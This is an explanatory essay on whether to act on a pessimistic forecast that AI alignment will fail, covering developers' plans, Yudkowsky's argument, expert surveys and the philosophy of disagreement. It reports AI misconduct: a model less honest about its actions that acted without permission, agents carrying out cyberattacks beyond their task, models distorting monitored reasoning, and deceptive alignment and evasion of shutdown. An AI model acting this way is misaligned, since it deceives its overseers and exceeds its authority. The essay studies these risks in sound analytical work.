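# Acting on a pessimistic AI forecast that most experts do not share

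## The shared plan, the forecast against it, and the decision to be made

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The leading AI companies expect to reach it through machine learning, in which developers use an optimisation procedure to adjust billions of numbers until a system does well on its training tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour by hand. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. No one can yet guarantee alignment, and most of the field follows a mainline plan of developing AI by machine learning without that guarantee, improving alignment and monitoring along the way, and slowing or stopping if tests show danger.

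Some researchers expect the plan to fail. They forecast that transformative AI will come through machine learning before anyone has a method that would align it. Most experts think the danger is lower. A researcher choosing a job, a foundation choosing grants or a government choosing a policy may still find the pessimists' arguments persuasive, and must then decide how far to act on the forecast despite that disagreement.

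Discussions of that decision use two further terms. An inside view is a judgment someone reaches from their own model of how a thing works, before taking into account what others think. P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe on the scale of extinction. It combines a judgment about how hard alignment is with one about how the world will respond. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless, but expects governments to halt development in time, can have a lower P(doom) than someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard and expects nobody to take care. P(doom) alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to leave the mainline plan.

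### The plan as developers describe it in 2026

Developers build on the training they already do. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes two families of alignment method now in use in *An Alien Mind* (2026). In the first, a second AI usually grades the model's actions against a written statement of good behaviour, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the well-graded actions more common. The second draws on the human text that the model learned from early in training. Developers add material that shows good conduct, or steer the model towards the better-behaved part of what it has learned.

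Pachocki acknowledges that graded training works well on average but depends on how many situations the graders covered. He adds that a model that has learned good conduct from text can lose it under further training on very hard objectives, by learning to make its decent-sounding reasoning serve the goal. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that progress in alignment may still not outpace progress in general intelligence.

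Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses. OpenAI has mainly relied on reading the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says this method is becoming less effective because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

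The most ambitious part of the plan is to have AI systems help align their successors. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's aim of building automated researchers that work under human supervision, so that each generation of AI helps make the next one safer and easier to control. Much of the technology already exists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that Claude led 26% of its model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February (*Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company. These figures cover all research, not just alignment, and the same workforce that could speed up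 alignment also speeds up the capabilities that alignment has to keep pace with.

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it goes to customers. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during training it relies mostly on monitoring and isolation from the internet, because it cannot yet trust the model's alignment, and that it asks for more evidence of alignment as the model gains access to more of the world. These reviews led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good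 evidence that a developer will hold back a model that does visibly worse on its tests, but much weaker evidence about the case that worries the pessimists, in which a model passes the tests and is dangerous anyway.

Companies write the rules for such decisions into safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation group METR, lists among their shared features a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before its safeguards are ready. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, and commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. One threshold concerns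 the automation of AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI-driven research plausibly doubles the pace of progress. The policy recommends that any developer at that point make a strong argument either that training has not given its models dangerous goals or that the models are unlikely for some other reason to cause a catastrophe on their own.

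That recommendation is for the industry as a whole, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It does promise to delay if it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise does not apply in a close race, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. So the safety of the whole plan depends on an instruction to slow or stop that is firmest when the company would give up the least by stopping.

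During 2026 several developers moved towards slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). But he stayed within the mainline plan. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

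Critics think this is too little to count as a plan. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, describes it as improving alignment and monitoring step by step and hoping for the best. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, reads Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month, but grants that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. Whether a month or a year is enough depends on how hard the remaining problem is, and the pessimists have a detailed view of that.

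### The argument that the plan will fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long worked on alignment, gave the fullest short statement of the case in *AGI Ruin* (2022). *AGI Ruin* lists dozens of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success and would accept a system that carried out one decisive task with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible in principle, and guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. But he claims that nobody is on course to discover what that textbook would contain in time.

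The argument is a chain of four claims. The first, which many of its opponents accept, is that machine learning will reach transformative AI soon. Pachocki strongly expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Lehane and Amodei also say that AI is starting to speed up its own development. The dispute with the developers is mostly about the claims that follow.

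The pessimists next claim that training does not reliably instil the goals that developers intend. Training rewards behaviour, and many inner goals can produce the same behaviour on the training tasks. Yudkowsky's chief example is natural selection, which optimised human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. He thinks no one knows how to give a system a particular goal, or how to verify that the system has it. A system can also earn a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who give the reward. Even honest human graders make systematic errors, and a system that learns their judgments perfectly learns those errors too.

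Natural selection is a single case, and no engineer could read the organism's reasoning or change its surroundings when something went wrong. It shows that an optimiser can produce a mind with other goals, but not how often training by careful developers would do so. Recent experience gives the example some support. In July 2026, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to one boundary, since they did not try to manipulate people, but took other actions against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. Both camps can cite this partial alignment as evidence.

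The next claim is that alignment methods that work on weaker systems will fail on stronger ones. Developers cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards, so they have to align it in safe conditions and rely on the result carrying over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects abilities to carry over better than goals, because training corrects false beliefs when they lead to wrong predictions but does not correct an unintended goal that happens to score well on every test.

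He also argues from the order in which problems appear. One problem is that a system may deliberately look aligned to fool its developers. If this problem appears around the middle of the sequence as systems grow more capable, then about half of the problems will first arise in systems that may already be hiding them, and tests of earlier models will have given no direct experience of them. In a 2022 essay on how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, focused on the transition from weak to strong systems. He complained that most research programmes work on other difficulties and leave this one untouched.

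The argument ends with the claim that a failure at this level leaves no second try. Engineers usually learn from accidents, and Yudkowsky thinks that with unlimited retries people would solve alignment too, but a misaligned system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to learn from the failure. Time is also limited, because chips are widespread and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. He supposes that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the general public in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that its title is true if the builders use anything like present techniques.

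The argument needs all four claims to be true, so moderate doubt about each adds up. As an illustration, someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. That is far below the near-certainty the pessimists express, but still high enough to be very worrying.

### The reply from those who think the plan can work

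Defenders of the plan mainly reply that nobody has shown alignment to be hard at the stage where it first matters, and that ordinary, imperfect measures combined with some luck could be enough. In their view, developers must first build AI systems of roughly human ability that are safe to use. Then the world must keep anyone from deploying something much more dangerous, and the safe systems could help with that.

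Defenders of the plan argue that developers could make systems of roughly human ability safe. They point out that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing already has the concept of doing what a supervisor really wants, and a modest amount of further training might be enough to make it act on that concept. The model also has the concept of fooling the supervisor, but this may be hard for a system no cleverer than its overseers, even if the audits are basic. Nothing in present methods clearly produces a system with vast ambitions of its own. Developers can also take measures that need no new theory. They can train AI watchdogs to argue that other AI systems are dangerous, attack their own models to expose bad behaviour, and perhaps train on a model's internal states as well as its outputs.

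If these measures work, large numbers of safe AI researchers could look for an alignment method that needs few resources and still works as systems grow stronger, or produce a demonstration of danger convincing enough that governments impose strict standards. They might also fix enough security holes to make containing a dangerous system practical. Aligned systems would then outnumber stray misaligned ones. Defenders of the plan concede that capability might jump too quickly for any of this. They answer that AI researchers could do a great deal of work in even a few months, and that automated research might at first increase the number of AI systems more than the ability of each.

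Developments in 2026 partly weaken and partly support this reply. Its proponents developed it when the leading models had been trained heavily on text and with very little reinforcement learning, a mix they considered relatively favourable. Developers have since made reinforcement learning on hard tasks central, and this change is the subject of Pachocki's worry about models that learn to distort their reasoning. But the expectation that AI would soon do much of the research has come true.

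The two camps disagree most sharply about whether there will be a stage when AI is capable enough to make real progress on alignment but still weak enough for people to check its work and survive its mistakes. The mainline plan depends on such a stage, and Yudkowsky denies that a useful one exists. He argues that any AI strong enough to stop others from building a dangerous one would make plans that people can't fully check. His argument is strongest against a plan that relies on a single dramatic act by one AI. It is weaker against the slower route the plan's defenders have in mind, where AI systems produce evidence and methods that people then use through ordinary institutions. However, that route requires time and institutions willing to act on what they learn.

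### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who debate the forecast often treat the move from "the pessimists are right" to "we should do something else" as one step, but it involves three claims: that the forecast is true, that the mainline plan will fail, and that some other plan would do better.

The pessimists forecast that, at the present pace, transformative AI will arrive before a method to align it. They infer that the mainline plan will fail, but this does not follow from the forecast alone, because the plan includes an instruction to stop. If tests revealed the danger and developers and governments acted on the results, the lack of an alignment method would lead to a halt rather than a catastrophe. The inference therefore also requires either that the tests will miss the danger or that competition will keep developers from stopping. The pessimists' argument about deception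 supports the first premise, and Anthropic's refusal to commit to stopping while rivals continue lends some support to the second.

Even a doomed plan can be the best one available. Imagine a foundation that pays for most of the safety work inside AI companies and is thinking of moving all its money to a campaign for a worldwide halt. Every number here is invented for illustration. Suppose that the forecast is true and that staying with the mainline plan leaves a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so that the plan very probably fails. Suppose also that the campaign has a 10% chance of bringing about a halt, and that a halt would last long enough for someone to solve alignment 30% of the time. If the campaign fails, development goes on with less safety work than before, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 1%. The foundation's overall chance after moving its money is

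0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.039,

or 3.9%. The pessimists are right about the technology and right about the plan, and the foundation still does better to stay. Now raise the chance of achieving a halt from 10% to 30% and leave everything else alone. The result becomes 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.097, or 9.7%, and moving the money is nearly twice as good as staying. What changed was a figure about politics, and no argument about machine learning could have supplied it.

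*AGI Ruin* contains a real example of the same gap. In 2022 Yudkowsky was as sure as anyone that the current path led to disaster, yet he did not think people could simply decide not to build AGI. He wrote that if every powerful developer held back, that would only postpone the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress came to a severe halt across the whole Earth. The 2025 book asks for a halt on roughly that scale. The forecast had hardly changed by then, so the case for a halt has to depend on other considerations, mainly whether governments could bring one about.

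Someone can also reject the forecast and still think a different plan would do better, for example because slower development would give societies time to adapt to economic upheaval.

### Staying, switching and hedging

Someone weighing the forecast has three broad choices. They can stay with the mainline plan, which in its 2026 form includes support for a slower pace and legally binding safety rules. They can switch, leaving that plan to work for a halt or long delay in frontier AI development, the building of systems more capable than any that now exist. Or they can follow a hedged plan, staying with the mainline plan while building the means for a government or group of companies to halt development later if it decides to.

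Developers now talk openly of slowing down, which makes it harder to tell staying with the mainline plan from switching. Under the mainline plan, development continues unless there is evidence of danger, whereas those who switch want it to stop until someone can show that it is safe. Rules such as Anthropic's demand for a strong safety argument at high capability levels are a partial step towards stopping by default, but a developer that will not follow them unless others do is still on the mainline plan.

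The hedged plan overlaps considerably with what developers already propose. Lehane wants governments to agree on measures of how far AI has automated its own development, and on standards for when to slow or stop. The Indian Express describes Amodei's proposal that each company give outside evaluators ongoing access, like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Supporters of the mainline plan can want these things as ordinary precautions. People who take the pessimistic forecast seriously have a further reason to want them, because a halt would be very hard to agree on, and harder to keep, if nobody could measure or verify it.

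## Finding out what experts forecast and why they disagree

The weight the pessimistic forecast deserves depends partly on how many informed people reject it and which part they reject. It helps to separate three questions: how likely an AI catastrophe is, whether present alignment methods will fail, and whether development should slow down.

One person can give them quite different answers. Imagine two advisers to the foundation in the earlier example, again with invented numbers. The first thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody will have a method of alignment in time, but expects governments to prevent catastrophe in seven out of eight such cases. The second thinks alignment has a 20% chance of failing and that half of such failures would end in catastrophe. If failed alignment is the only route to catastrophe, both advisers have a P(doom) of 10% (0.8 × 0.125 and 0.2 × 0.5), but only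 the first accepts the pessimistic forecast.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The best-known figures date from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Respondents gave it a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 58% of them gave it at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

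These figures limit how many outright pessimists there can have been. Let p be the share of respondents who gave 50% or more. Even if everyone else gave the lowest answer that fits the published figures, the mean would be

0.5p + 0.1 × (0.38 − p) + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.048 + 0.4p.

Since the mean answer was 9%, at most about one respondent in ten thought an outcome as bad as extinction was at least as likely as not. By the same calculation, at most about one in twenty put the chance at 90% or more. The true shares are probably lower. Near-certainty like Yudkowsky's is therefore rare among AI researchers, though many of them think the risk is 10% or more.

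The answers also depend on wording. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three more direct questions about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the share who put the risk above 10% ranged from 41% to 51%. The highest share came from a question about losing control of AI, which is odd because the general question, at 47%, covered loss of control and every other route. Different people answered each version, so this gap could be due to chance. The gap in the timing forecasts is too large for that. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better than people by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. The 5% median is good evidence that most researchers did not dismiss the danger, but it is not a precise measurement.

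Only 15% of the researchers invited took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the doomers' point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey's figures are too high. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by paying respondents and revealing little about the subject in advance, and they found no large bias when they checked. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so committed campaigners can't have dominated the sample. Those who had thought more about AI risk did give higher probabilities, perhaps because thinking about it makes people worry or because worried people think about it more.

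O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. In June and July 2024 they asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 answered this question. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) were all more common. Karanam gives the team's full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, where another 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control and 2.0% concerned advanced AI in general. These two categories and existential risk together cover at most 9.4% of answers, because the team could put one answer in several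 categories.

The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The UCL result shows that few researchers worry most about extinction, but it doesn't show how likely the rest think extinction is. Respondents were optimistic overall, and only 9% thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Selection bias could affect the UCL survey even more than the 2023 survey, because the UCL team offered no payment and the responses it analysed came from about 4% of the people it invited. Researchers interested in AI's effects on society had the most reason to reply.

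The highest figures come from people who specialise in AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual. It put the chance for misaligned AI at about 17%, falling to 9% if companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

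These numbers are not directly comparable with forecasts of extinction. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to institutions. An expert who expects one very expensive AI failure but no threat to human survival could give a high estimate. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that worried experts may have been more likely to volunteer, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own specialities, where concern may be greatest.

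### Whether experts expect alignment to fail

None of these surveys included a direct question about whether transformative AI will arrive before a method to align it. Answers to the closest questions supported the pessimists more than answers about extinction did. Grace and colleagues described to respondents the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who responded, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. On another question, 61% thought it unlikely that users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to learn its true reasons for a decision. But respondents did not generally think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

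Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to find the beliefs behind their views on AI risk. The respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn them off. The other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. About half the sample (51%) expected such drives to emerge, while 43% thought people overstate the catastrophic risks.

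Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about AI safety research. About 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Field suggests that better communication should start with such concepts. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the correlation can't show that reading would change anyone's mind. The sample is also weak, because only 10% of the people Field contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme he belonged to.

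Many experts may reject the pessimistic forecast because they doubt that current methods can produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents agreed that existing machine learning methods can do so, with AGI defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. People with this view can have a low P(doom) without any confidence in alignment, because they don't expect machine learning to advance far enough to be dangerous. If further progress changes their minds, they would need another reason for a low P(doom).

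Researchers who work on self-improving AI are less likely to doubt that first step. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

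Both groups had explanations for the split. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out wrong, and that their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one participant said that talking about an intelligence explosion at a university could make a person look like a crackpot. Some company researchers also acknowledged that strong believers often leave academia for the companies, and more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's model research by August 2026, which favours the company researchers' view of the path to automation but does not settle how dangerous that path is. The "20 of 25" figure also does not describe the whole field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the participants through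 personal contacts and recommendations, and recruited most of the others through papers and workshops on closely related subjects.

### Whether experts want development to slow

Experts' views on AI risk do not by themselves determine how fast they want AI to progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race should not have kept anyone from choosing a slower pace. At the same time, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

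Respondents gave more cautious answers to Field's question about when people should build AGI. While 23% said as fast as possible and 28% said soon, about half said "eventually, but not soon" (42%) or never (7%). In the interviews, participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a company crossed them. Some thought that verification would be extremely difficult, or that a limit set too early would block useful work. Most participants liked measures to make companies' research more transparent.

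Few experts therefore share a pessimist's expectation of catastrophe, but about half of Field's sample also don't want AGI soon, and a large majority of the 2023 respondents also want more safety work. These results don't show majority support for the switch, since someone can want AGI to come later without wanting to leave the mainline plan and campaign for a halt.

### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

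In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the two sides would agree if they understood each other better, which surveys cannot show. It used an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 sceptics had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

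The participants worked for eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, and the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read a set of arguments for AI risk and questioned outside experts. The institute defined an existential catastrophe strictly, as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

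The forecasts changed very little. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. Yet each side could state the other's best arguments accurately. This is evidence against Field's hope that familiarity with the arguments would bring experts closer to agreement, at least for people who already have firm views.

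The concerned participants' forecasts ranged from 4% to 65% at the start and from 2.4% to 55% at the end. Even in this group, chosen for its concern, nobody was close to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. The medians do not show how common either view is, because the institute chose people for their disagreement and there were only 11 on each side.

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, observations that would change their forecasts if they came true. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked a crux by how much its answer would move someone on average, taking into account how likely each answer was. In one of their examples, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She gives a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't she will lower it to 15.7%. The two possible forecasts, weighted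 by their chances, must average out to her present one:

0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

The same rule explains why no crux could be expected to move the sceptics far. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will learn something that raises their estimate to 1%.

The table gives each group's median estimate of how likely an event was to happen by 2030, then its median forecast of catastrophe if it did. For comparison, the starting medians were 25% and 0.10%.

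| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that leading AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
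| Most people who have studied it carefully accept an in-principle solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% | 9% | 3% | 0.09% |

The evaluators' finding was among the best cruxes for both groups. With such a finding, the sceptics would have raised their forecast about tenfold. Some members of the concerned group would have become less worried if years passed without one, although the group's median in the first row doesn't show these individual changes. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning whether evaluators had made the finding would be expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5. Some popular topics, including faster US economic growth and a law requiring tests before deployment, made little difference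 to either group's forecasts.

Both camps gave only a 5% chance to an accepted solution to alignment by 2030, but they disagreed about what would follow from one. A solution would have cut the concerned group's forecast to 2%. The sceptics would not have changed theirs, because they did not think human survival this century depended on a solution. A sceptic could reasonably expect methods that fall short of a full theoretical solution to be enough.

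The concerned group's forecast drops to 9% if a pause happens, but most participants seem to have treated such events as evidence of what kind of world they would be in. A world that can agree on a pause and enforce it is probably more competent in other ways too, so the drop is not an estimate of what the pause itself would achieve.

For each group, the most informative event before 2030 was a change of mind by people it already trusted. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the concerned group trusted alignment researchers. Relying on them can be sensible, since they may have seen new evidence, but it also means the two groups could watch the same events and still disagree for years.

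### What the two camps disagree about

The disagreement is largely about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. When they were asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

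The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted arguments that need many steps to reach extinction. The concerned group put more weight on theory, and started from how often more intelligent species have wiped out less intelligent ones. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade the sceptics far more than another argument would.

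Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They used several language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, claims about cause and effect, and values. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. For example, Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, agreed on the current state of the technology and on the unacceptability of extinction. They disagreed about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from failures. Guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and what they say on air may not reflect how they reached their views. But the result suggests that evidence could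 in principle settle much of the dispute, even if it arrives too late to help with the decision.

### What shifted in 2026

During 2026, several researchers publicly gave probabilities of catastrophe between 10% and 50%. More than a third of the researchers surveyed in 2023 already gave 10% or more, so this is less of a change than it might seem. Researchers who choose to publish a number may also not be typical. Still, their statements show that such views are respectable, which may encourage academics who had kept quiet for fear of ridicule to speak up.

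The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also endorsed slower development, with Anthropic's Amodei doing so in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Their endorsements count for more because they can directly affect the pace. In 2023 more researchers wanted faster progress than slower progress, but those who wanted it slower now have these three executives on their side. The executives' motives are hard to judge. Slower progress could cost their companies revenue, which makes their statements more credible, but rules that slow everyone could also protect the leading companies from rivals.

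It is not clear whether the wider field has moved with them. The larger surveys had all finished by November 2025. Cybernews, an online news outlet, polled 103 researchers in October 2026, but the poll is weak evidence. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and people who choose to answer a poll are rarely a random sample.

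A company head can call for a slower pace without accepting the pessimists' view of the risk. He may want another year for safety work because he thinks the mainline plan will succeed if it gets one. Amodei rejected a halt in November, two months after calling for a slower pace. On the evidence so far, people who want to slow AI development have gained powerful allies, but those who think catastrophe is more likely than not, or who want to abandon the mainline plan, are still a minority.

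## Turning a contested forecast into a probability to act on

Minorities are sometimes right, so the number of experts who reject the pessimistic forecast is not enough to determine how likely it is. Someone who has to act needs an all-things-considered credence, which is the probability they hold after accounting for other people's judgments and the chance that their own argument is flawed. This can differ greatly from their inside view, the probability based on their own argument alone.

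The foundation from the earlier example can show how far, again with invented numbers. Its director has studied the pessimists' argument and finds it convincing, and her inside view is a 90% chance that the mainline plan will fail. A fifth of the experts she consults agree with her, and the rest say 10%. A director who started at 10% would have the same problem, since a fifth of the experts would think he was badly wrong. Writers on the subject mostly address the person with the unusual view, but their arguments apply to both directors.

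### Disagreement between equals

The philosophical debate starts from epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally competent on a question. In David Christensen's best-known example, from 2007, two friends with the same record at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill equally, and one calculates a share of $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should lose much of their confidence until someone checks the sum. In the same year Adam Elga defended the equal weight view, a general rule that a person who disagrees with a peer should think the peer just as likely to be right. Otherwise, Elga argued, someone could decide that they were probably right in each of a long series of disagreements and conclude that they were the better judge, without ever having checked an answer.

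Conciliatory views like these depend on a rule that a person may give a peer's opinion less weight for a reason unrelated to the dispute, such as the peer having drunk three glasses of wine with dinner, but not simply because the peer reached a different answer. The director therefore can't dismiss a sceptic as confused just because he rejects an argument she finds convincing.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other says 80%. Under that view both move to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly must move as far as the person who misread it. In 2010 Kelly proposed instead that a reasonable belief depends on the original evidence as well as on what peers think of it. Someone who has reasoned well may stay closer to their first answer,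 although Kelly accepts that the opinions of many independent peers can outweigh everything else.

Kelly is right that evidence still matters after people have turned it into numbers. But his view is hard to apply, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as someone who has read it correctly, and both can appeal to Kelly. The director needs a policy that works well even though she can't tell whether she has misread the evidence. Kelly's view gives her a good reason to keep checking the argument, but a much weaker reason to keep acting on a probability of 90%.

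### Epistemic modesty and the case against it

Lewis argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer, which is about as far as the conciliatory view can go. In his example, Adam gives an 80% chance that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, gives 40%, after each has heard all the other's reasons. An outsider who knows only these facts would do best, on average, to say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

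Lewis argues that the midpoint already accounts for Adam's reasons, because his 80% sums them up, and that moving back towards his own view would count them twice. The same goes for the director. If she is one of 100 peers, changing her answer from 10% to 90% raises the group's average by less than one percentage point.

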